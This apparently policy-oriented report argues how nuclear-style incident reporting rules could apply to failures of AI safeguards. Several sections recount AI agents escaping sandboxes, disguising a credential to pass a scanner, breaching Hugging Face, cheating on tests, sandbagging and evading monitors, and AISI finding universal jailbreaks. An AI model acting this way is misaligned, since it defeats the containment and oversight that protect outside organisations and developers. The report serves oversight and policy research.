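With $m$ at 0.1 per cent, the overall rate is 1.1 per cent when one dangerous request in 100 uses the bypass, and about 50 per cent when half of them do. The bypass acts like a routing error that lets some traffic skip the classifier, except that the share grows as more people learn of the bypass. The developer's random test still gives 0.1 per cent, because none of its prompts use the bypass.

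### Have safeguards held against expert testers?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks safeguards with the developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that in every system tested, AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works across many different harmful requests. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

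The effort needed to defeat safeguards had risen in at least one area. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for another model released six months later, which AISI calls a 40-fold difference. However, the expert used a publicly known weakness against the first model and had to develop a new attack for the second, so part of the gap reflects whether a working attack was already public.

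Progress was also uneven. Some recent systems failed against basic, widely available attack methods, and safeguards for subjects other than biology were often much weaker. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In one comparison, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the differences depend mostly on how much work each company puts into its defences.

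Safeguards didn't hold completely in 2026 either. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing on the next model, often within hours. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including the monitor's written reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

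OpenAI had more success against its own attacks. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of cyber tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added protections. This result covers only that one attack, and AISI found others.

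GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, appears to be harder to attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. *Safety overview* (2026) adds that OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

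OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make finding them slow and expensive. It worries less about a bypass that works for a single answer, since a serious cyberattack would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

This argument is reasonable for isolated misses. On a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6 per cent of dangerous cyber examples. If it missed a fifth of exchanges and the misses were independent, a ten-exchange attack would get through about once in ten million tries. But a universal jailbreak that worked on 99 per cent of exchanges would get the same attack through about 90 per cent of the time. The jailbreak is a common cause of failure at every exchange, so the large number of exchanges offers little protection against it.

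### When the model is the attacker

Unlike reactor fuel in its cladding, a capable AI agent may look for a way out of its test environment if leaving would help it finish a task. OpenAI's agents did this before they broke into Hugging Face.

AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cyber tests with clear rules. All five tried to get round them, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Taking a forbidden shortcut is different from escaping, but on one impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

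Suppose a test environment has a gap that an agent finds once in 100,000 attempts. A team that checks it with 1,000 attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the gap. In training with a million attempts, agents would find it about ten times. If leaving the environment produced better results, reinforcement learning could reward it, and the training itself would then raise the failure rate.

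Monitors have a similar problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions overall, but also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor can therefore become less effective when a company connects it to a new model, even if nobody changes the monitor. Tests may not reveal this. AISI warned in November 2026 that the choice of attack can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading.

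The closest nuclear counterpart is an employee who turns against the plant. US plants check criminal records, require psychological assessments and train staff to notice troubling behaviour. Developers can study a model's behaviour too, but a model, unlike an employee, can run as thousands of copies.

### How nuclear plants prepare for attackers

The NRC's security rules start from a description of the attacker, called the design basis threat, rather than from a failure rate. A plant must be able to defend against attackers up to that level. One version of the threat covers sabotage that could release radiation, and another covers the theft of nuclear material.

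The threat to a nuclear plant can grow even if the plant's defences haven't weakened. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued a series of orders that added to the design basis threat (the attackers a plant must be able to stop) and required better training and defences.

Plants test their defences with tactical drills and "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to defeat the guards. The rules require four drills a year, and every member of each shift must take part in a force-on-force exercise annually.

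Plants must also report some security weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Until 2023 they had one hour to report any physical security event. The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced that single deadline with several that depend on how serious the event is. Under 10 CFR 73.1200 (eCFR, *Notification of physical security events*, text as of July 2026), a plant has 15 minutes to report an actual or imminent attack and one hour to report an attempted theft of nuclear material or an attempt to cause significant damage.

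The four-hour category includes the discovery of a "previously unrecognized or unidentified vulnerability" that could prevent a plant from carrying out its protective strategy for any target set. A target set is, roughly, a group of equipment whose combined loss would endanger the reactor. The clause has no exception for a vulnerability that the plant fixes immediately.

The eight-hour category covers a failure, degradation or vulnerability in a security system that could let in an unauthorised person or contraband. The plant has to call only if it didn't put compensatory measures in place within the time allowed. If a camera breaks and a guard takes its place in time, the plant doesn't have to call.

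Under the current rule, a plant must still record some events it doesn't report. An older version, which FindLaw reproduces, gave plants 24 hours to log a weakness they had compensated for. The current rule also lets a plant withdraw a report if new information shows that the event wasn't reportable, for example because the police found no malicious intent. A written follow-up, when required, must give the root cause, any compensatory measures, and whether the same equipment has failed before, according to the eCFR.

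These rules may soon loosen. In June 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed halving drills to two a year and requiring each member of a shift to join a force-on-force exercise only once every three years. Plants would still hold at least one full exercise a year. They would no longer write follow-up reports after 15-minute or 8-hour notices. For the 8-hour events, an inspector could follow up during the next routine inspection.

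The NRC argues that plants now have mature training programmes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replies that the plan would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists. The comment period closed on 27 July. Even if the NRC is right about plant guards, AI developers would have little reason to test their defences less often, because testers can find a new bypass in hours.

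The NRC also wants to remove the separate notifications for cyberattacks, because no plant has ever made one. Plants have reported these events under the safety rules or the physical security rules. This is a reason not to assume that companies would use a special category for attacks on AI safeguards.

### Which set of rules fits AI?

The security rules fit better than the barrier rules when somebody deliberately defeats a misuse safeguard or weight protection. A classifier that an engineer disconnects by mistake has failed in much the same way as a pump, so the barrier rules work well for it. The developer may not know the cause at first, but if harmful answers are getting through, it should report that and investigate afterwards.

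The security rules don't transfer perfectly to AI either. A raid on a nuclear plant needs people and weapons, and the attackers can't rehearse it repeatedly on the real plant. An attacker can try to get past an AI model's safeguards from home, and a bypass that works for one customer will probably work for the rest. The people writing an AI rule therefore have to expect frequent discoveries of new bypasses, whereas plant operators can treat a serious new vulnerability as a rare event.

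The design basis threat is probably the most useful idea to borrow. OpenAI already has something like it. The company designs its cyber safeguards partly to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. It also tries to deny stronger groups extra help in three scenarios, including a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. But OpenAI chose these attackers itself. A regulator could set a minimum threat and raise it as attackers improve, as the NRC did after the September 11 attacks.

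### Should "degraded" mean easier to defeat?

A developer could credit a safeguard with requiring a certain level of effort to defeat, instead of with a certain miss rate. For example, it might claim that a skilled team with ordinary customer access takes 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The safeguard would count as degraded if the average fell below 40 hours. This definition fits OpenAI's stated aim of making attacks slow and expensive, and it covers attacks that a random test misses.

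One quick jailbreak is weak evidence, though. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find on average, and the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, a team will still succeed within 5 hours about 12 per cent of the time. The chance that three independent teams would all do so is about 1 in 600. A single fast result should therefore start an evaluation, and several would be good evidence that the claim is wrong.

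The claim also has to specify the testers' skill and access, since AISI's teams had information about GPT-5.6's safeguards that ordinary customers wouldn't have. Automated attacks would be easier to compare, because a developer could run the same program with the same computing budget every month. But like a fixed set of test prompts, a fixed program can't show whether attackers have improved, so the developer would also need human testers and newer programs.

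Publishing a jailbreak can quickly undo a safeguard's protection. A jailbreak that took an expert 40 hours to find may take a novice ten minutes to copy, even though finding another would still take 40 hours. The relevant measure is the effort required by the easiest method available to attackers today. If a working universal jailbreak is public, the safeguard is degraded until the developer fixes it.

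Measures of an attacker's effort should include the risk of getting caught. The earlier attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of success on each attempt. If each failure also carries a 1 per cent chance of losing his account, he has only about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before the developer closes it. With ten accounts, his chance rises to about 61 per cent. An identity check that makes new accounts hard to get may therefore matter as much as a small improvement in the classifier. If the check stopped working, attacks would take less effort, even though the classifier's test results stayed the same.

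### Which bypasses should a developer report?

Reporting every bypass would overwhelm a regulator. If a request gets through once and the attacker can't repeat it, that failure belongs in the miss rate. A bypass deserves separate attention if it works reliably for many harmful requests. OpenAI asks its outside testers to look for bypasses of this kind, then checks the promising ones on longer tasks.

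A company should report a bypass even if it has already patched it. The nuclear rule for compensated failures would support an exemption for patched bypasses, but the four-hour rule requires a plant to report a vulnerability that could defeat its protective strategy even if the plant has already fixed it. Other AI developers may have the same weakness and still need to be told, and a fix may block only one version of an attack. A company shouldn't call a bypass patched until someone has tested the fix against the attack and close variations of it, on the version that customers use. AISI couldn't run such a test for GPT-5.5.

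The table shows how these distinctions might apply to models in use. It assumes the developer has stated in advance how much effort an attack should take and how quickly it will fix a bypass.

| What happens | Closest nuclear rule | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous request gets through once, and nobody can repeat it | Leakage within the licence limit | Count it in the miss rate |
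| Testers find a general, repeatable bypass with about the expected effort, and the developer fixes it on time | A security weakness with compensatory measures | Log it and send the log to the regulator regularly |
| The developer misses the deadline for fixing that bypass | The eight-hour rule | Report promptly |
| Testers find a general, repeatable bypass with far less effort than the developer claimed, or someone publishes one | The four-hour rule | Report promptly, even after a fix |
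| A fault disconnects a credited classifier | A degraded barrier | Report under the barrier rules |
| An agent finds an unknown route out of its test environment | The four-hour rule | Report promptly, even after closing the route |

Reports filed promptly, before a bypass is fixed, would have to be confidential at first because attackers could use them. If the log shows over time that testers keep finding a new universal jailbreak about six hours after each fix, the developer is closing individual gaps without making the safeguard harder to defeat. A regulator could treat this pattern as evidence of degradation, even if the developer fixed every jailbreak on time.

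Safeguards that contain agents need a stricter test than safeguards against misuse, because developers claim that a sealed environment has no way out, and one unknown route makes that claim false. The threat here is the model inside the environment, so the developer should test containment again before putting a more capable model in it.

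## Which past AI safeguard failures would have been reportable?

Criteria like the NRC's would have required OpenAI to report failures in its test environment about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They would also have covered a test environment that Anthropic wrongly believed to be cut off from the internet. They probably wouldn't have covered the bypass that led the US government to act against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June.

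These cases can be compared on five questions. Did a credited safeguard perform worse than the developer claimed? Did one cause defeat several layers? Was the condition outside the developer's safety analysis? Did an exclusion apply, such as the one for expected wear? How long did the developer take to disclose the failure, compared with the nuclear deadlines of eight hours by telephone and 60 days in writing? A case is reportable if the answer to any of the first three is yes and no exclusion applies. Where a developer hadn't set out a formal safety argument, the nearest substitute is its own description of what the safeguard was for.

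### OpenAI's persistent model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described failures during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, OpenAI instructed the model to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The task came from a public contest whose rules called for results on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those rules instead. Its sandbox should have blocked the posting, and earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, but this model spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted the results publicly.

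Nobody was hurt. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. In a different task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions and disguised a login credential to get past a scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. The company then restored limited access.

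The case meets two of the criteria. The sandbox failed to block outside access, which was its purpose, and OpenAI acknowledges that its pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour. It is less clear that one cause defeated several layers, because the model's persistence helped it against both the sandbox and the scanner, but each also had its own weakness.

OpenAI could argue that it restricted access to the model in order to find problems like these. That argument wouldn't excuse a nuclear plant from reporting, because plants must report serious defects they find during tests and shutdowns. OpenAI's staff were also using the model, so they were relying on the sandbox at the time.

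OpenAI's post gives no date for the failures or the pause, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have met the 60-day deadline. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards and then restored access several weeks before 20 July. A telephone report made within eight hours would therefore have come well before the public account, and very probably before the Hugging Face breach.

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

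The breach originated in tests using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company ran the tests without the classifiers it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. Many shared one set of login credentials for it.

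The problem began in training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't complete its task without the internet tried and failed to reach it through Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory.

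OpenAI's staff saw evidence of the problem on three occasions. For each one, the table shows what they did and when a nuclear plant's written report would have been due if the 60 days had started that day.

| Date | What staff found | What they did | Time left before the break-in of 11 July | Written report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed | OpenAI describes no response at the time | 46 days | 25 July |
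| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test that was using the message board | Advised that the test didn't need to stop | 14 days | 26 August |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws | 6 days | 3 September |

All three written reports would have been due after the break-in. Only the telephone rule could have warned anyone outside OpenAI in time, which counts against the nuclear industry's argument that written reports are the useful ones. A nuclear plant's operator may have 60 days to explain a corroded pipe, but OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to go from first running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

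The May discovery is the clearest case for a report. The sandbox was supposed to prevent uncontrolled internet access, and agents had found a way through it. Artifactory was also a common cause of failure, because it let agents out of the sandbox and let supposedly separate agents communicate. OpenAI describes the coordination between tests as unexpected, so it was also outside the company's analysis.

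Whether OpenAI had discovered the condition by 27 June depends on what counts as discovery. Staff had linked the activity to the message board, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. The leaders' ignorance wouldn't matter under the NRC's general rule, which counts the reporting period from the first sighting. But under the 2024 definition for degraded barriers, OpenAI could have argued that nobody had finished evaluating the condition until 5 July. That argument would have used up eight of the fourteen days before the break-in.

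Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees, acknowledging in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

### A repair that lasted two days

The 5 July case shows the danger of excusing companies from reporting weaknesses they have already fixed, as the nuclear security rules sometimes do. OpenAI appeared to have fixed this weakness. It put the rebuilt Artifactory into service early on 6 July, told the software's maker about the flaw the same day, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service started, agents reached the internet again. They then exploited a flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about.

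The repair also left the models unchanged. The agents that created a second message board on 8 July had trained while the first one existed. OpenAI's later review of one of the training runs behind this model found that agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Unlike a reactor, a model can learn from a containment failure that happens during training. The developer therefore has to check what the model learned as well as fix the containment, and a report should cover both.

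Between 10 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's infrastructure using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

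METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox. The agents were trying to do well in the test. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The exception for "expected" behaviour shouldn't apply here. Developers have known for years that models look for shortcuts to a reward, and a company could try to rely on that, but OpenAI had not predicted that the shortcut would lead out of the sandbox.

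Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. An alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led staff to discover on 20 July that the company's models were behind the breach. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The full technical report followed on 26 August, 37 days after the discovery.

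By nuclear standards, OpenAI disclosed the break-in promptly once it knew about it, but it was much slower to disclose the failures that made the break-in possible. The public learned about the May escape in August, about 92 days after staff saw signs of it.

### Was the earlier pause a warning?

OpenAI hasn't said whether the persistent model that posted to GitHub was the one behind the breach, but in both cases the model kept working on a task it couldn't complete inside the sandbox and found a way out. A report on the first case would have described the danger in the second fairly accurately.

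But OpenAI would not have learned anything new by reporting to a regulator. The company seems to have lacked a way to apply the lesson elsewhere. After the first case, it added close monitoring of the persistent model's internal use. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused mostly on internal coding and less on research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

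A licensee event report could have helped here, because it has to cover earlier similar events at the same site. If OpenAI had been required to report both the GitHub posting and the May escape, whoever wrote the second report would have had to compare them, and might have asked why only one group of agents had the new monitor. This may be too optimistic, since on 27 June staff had specific evidence about the test environment that later failed, and they let the test continue. A regulator who received a call that evening could at least have asked why the test was continuing.

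### Anthropic's open test environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest were in April.

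In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment, knew that a misunderstanding between them had left the model with access.

In the most serious case, which involved four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials from a real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the target was real but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

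Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This figure mostly reflects how rarely a model used the open route to the internet to attack a real organisation. Where the misconfiguration existed, that route was open the whole time. A company that mistook the figure for the rate at which containment failed might call it acceptable.

The misunderstanding arguably also weakened a second layer, the models' safety training, because Anthropic had told them that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that its environment was simulated. It is a close call whether this counts as a common-cause failure, because Opus 4.7 continued even without that mistaken belief. The case is reportable anyway on the other two grounds, since Anthropic's safety analysis had assumed a sealed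 environment.

No exclusion seems to apply. Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring couldn't count as a working backup, because Anthropic had switched them off. It also wouldn't matter that an outside firm supplied the environment, since Anthropic relied on it. One report could cover both companies, as with a defective nuclear part.

A test environment usually exists only while the test is running, so by July the environments used in April were probably gone, leaving no faulty barrier to report. Under a rule limited to existing conditions, Anthropic could have corrected the configuration without reporting the earlier runs. The NRC's three-year look-back rule would have required a report on all of them.

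A look-back depends on what records the company has kept, though. Anthropic could review old tests because it had kept the transcripts. For Fable 5, it requires 30-day retention of customer data, and presents even that as a burdensome change from its usual practice. If a developer deletes its usage records after a month, it may never learn what happened during a two-year-old classifier failure. An AI rule with a three-year look-back would need to specify which records companies must keep, even if only logs showing when each safeguard was working.

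Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It would have missed an eight-hour deadline for a call, but the written account came more than seven weeks before a 60-day deadline. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so without the review these failures could have stayed hidden indefinitely.

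This is also the best evidence so far that one developer's report can lead another to find its own problem. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure, although the two defects were quite different. If OpenAI had disclosed the May escape in May, Anthropic might have started then. That would have been too late for the April incidents, and Anthropic doesn't give enough dates to show whether it would have prevented any of the others.

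### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a call with White House officials about something else. At their suggestion, he then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

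On 12 June, the government demanded that Anthropic take both models down. A source at the company told Axios the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours. At 5:21 p.m., the government issued a formal order barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

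The two sides also disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the answer.

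Whether the safeguard was degraded depends on what Anthropic had claimed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had said at launch that it expected narrow bypasses. It aimed only to keep them narrow and to make universal ones very hard to find. The Amazon bypass appears consistent with that claim. The safety analysis also covered it, and it would fall under an exception for failures that the developer predicted in writing.

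There is a reasonable argument that the bypasses of Anthropic's classifiers would not have been reportable. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through, and it says the bypasses reached only into this safety margin. Nuclear leakage limits also include a margin, and exceeding a limit is still reportable. The bypasses would be reportable if Anthropic's safety argument relied on the classifiers blocking everything inside the margin, but not if it relied only on their blocking the dangerous requests beyond it. The second option seems better for AI, because the first would encourage companies to shrink their margins. But a developer should have to choose one before launch.

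Anthropic had promised so little about narrow bypasses that almost nothing short of a universal jailbreak could have contradicted its claim. The regulator therefore needs a way to judge how serious a bypass is that doesn't depend on what the developer promised.

Anthropic has begun drafting a system for scoring safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since by Anthropic's account it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The proposal doesn't yet explain how to combine high scores on some criteria with low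 scores on others.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the lifting of the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

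A mandatory report might have helped Anthropic most. The government first heard about the bypass from a competitor's chief executive, and Anthropic made its case only after officials had become alarmed. An early notice with a comparison against other models would have given officials something to check. The periodic log to the regulator suggested for narrow bypasses would have been too slow. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, but it may not consider this one significant.

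Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, also describe a list of 111 organisations that the government had approved to use the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off one such company when the government asked. If the safety argument relied on government approval, Anthropic had weakened this access control by adding organisations without that approval. If it relied on Anthropic's own vetting, the addition may have been an ordinary change. Even if the suspicion about one company was correct, it wouldn't show which of the two the safety argument relied on.

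### Verdicts on a selected sample

These cases are weak evidence of how often safeguards fail. All of them come from two companies, both of which published detailed accounts. The Hugging Face breach became public because the victim noticed it, much as users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts. Failures that nobody outside the company notices are the least likely to appear in such a list, and they are the ones a reporting rule is meant to reveal. For instance, none of the cases involves a misuse classifier that simply stopped working. Such failures may be rare, or companies may not have disclosed them. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically.

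The table includes the classifiers that both companies turned off for their tests. Switching off a safeguard on purpose doesn't make it degraded, and a nuclear plant may also take equipment out of service temporarily. But the plant's technical specifications require certain other equipment to be working in the meantime. Under an AI rule without a similar condition, a company would have to report a classifier that failed for an hour but not one it turned off for months.

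| Case | Safeguard below its claim? | One cause, several layers? | Outside the safety analysis? | Exclusion? | Discovery to public disclosure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's persistent model gets out of its sandbox | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | At least several weeks | Reportable |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, May | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | About 92 days | Reportable, but absurd if only the 60-day rule applies: the report would be due after the breach |
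| Alert about the message board, 27 June | Yes | Yes | Arguably not, since staff had seen it in May | No | 60 days | Reportable; close call on when the clock starts |
| Agents take control of Artifactory, found 5 July | Yes | Yes | Partly | Possibly, if the rule excuses repaired weaknesses | 52 days | Reportable; absurd if the repair excuses it |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Partly: a new flaw, but a known pattern | No | 1 day | Reportable |
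| Anthropic's open test environment | Yes | Close call | Yes | No | About a week | Reportable under the look-back rule |
| Classifiers turned off for tests | No | No | No | Yes: deliberate and planned | Not applicable | Not reportable; absurd unless the rule requires working containment in the meantime |
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | Not on Anthropic's wording | Unclear | No | Yes: Anthropic had predicted narrow bypasses | 1 to 3 days, though the government heard from Amazon | Close call; probably an entry in the log |
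| Organisations added to the Mythos list | Depends on whose approval the safety argument relied on | No | Unclear | No | Unclear; Anthropic told the government itself | Close call |

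## Would a duty to report weaknesses discourage companies from looking for them?

A duty to report could discourage companies from looking for weaknesses if reporting a flaw harms them more than finding it early helps them. Nuclear plant operators can't easily respond by looking less, because their licences require regular tests. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how hard to look, so a reporting duty on its own could leave a regulator knowing less than before.

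Outsiders' knowledge of AI failures already depends on how hard developers look for them. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Anthropic's first search of its test records found three break-ins but missed a fourth.

### When looking stops paying

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a company must spend $1 million to look for a flaw in a safeguard, has a 20% chance of finding one, and would spend $5 million to fix it. If the company doesn't look, a flaw has a 10% chance of coming to light in some damaging way, such as an attack, at a cost of $150 million. Looking costs an average of $1 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $2 million and avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × $150 million = $3 million, so the company looks.

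Now suppose a new law makes the company report every flaw it finds, and each report costs it 10. Looking costs 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 and still avoids only 3, so the company stops looking. The regulator gets no report, and any flaw the company would have fixed without the law stays in place. If larger fines raise the cost of exposure to 250, not looking costs 5, so the company looks again.

More generally, let $c$ be the cost of looking, $q$ the chance of finding a flaw, $f$ the cost of fixing it and $r$ the cost of reporting it. If an unfound flaw has a chance $e$ of exposure at a cost of $L$, looking pays only when

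$$r < eL - f - \frac{c}{q}$$

The company will tolerate a reporting cost of up to 5 with the original numbers, and up to 15 with exposure at 250.

Paperwork is probably a small part of what would discourage companies from looking for weaknesses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects each extra report to be fairly cheap for developers that already write safety cases and publish evaluation results, although it doesn't estimate the cost. Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity are likely to matter more, and a regulator can change some of these.

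| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking | Does the company look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Duty to report, at a cost of 10 per flaw | 4 | 3 | No |
| The same duty, with exposure costing 250 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Leniency cuts the reporting cost to 3 | 2.6 | 3 | Yes |
| Mandatory testing, with an expected penalty of 2 for skipping it | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Outside testers also look | 4 | 4.5 | Yes |
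| Leniency for reports, but immunity also halves the cost of exposure | 2.6 | 1.5 | No |

The row on outside testers is based on the assumption that they find half of the flaws the company would have missed, and that each flaw they find costs the company 30 in repairs, reporting and penalties. Each of the remaining flaws still has a 0.1 chance of costing 150. The last row shows that leniency can backfire, because a company that gets legal protection whether or not it looked for flaws has less to fear from one it never found.

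Under mandatory testing, a company can still run a bad test. Suppose a superficial test costs 0.2 and finds only one flaw in ten. Including the cost of the flaws it misses, it costs the company 3.2 on average, less than either a proper test or a penalty for skipping one. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives a real example of a limited required test. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but manufacturers don't have to test for heavier riders or check how long the brake cables last.

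### What the economic models leave out

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, they publish only good results. Customers become suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never looked. Companies therefore investigate more than they would under mandatory disclosure, and either rule can be better for society.

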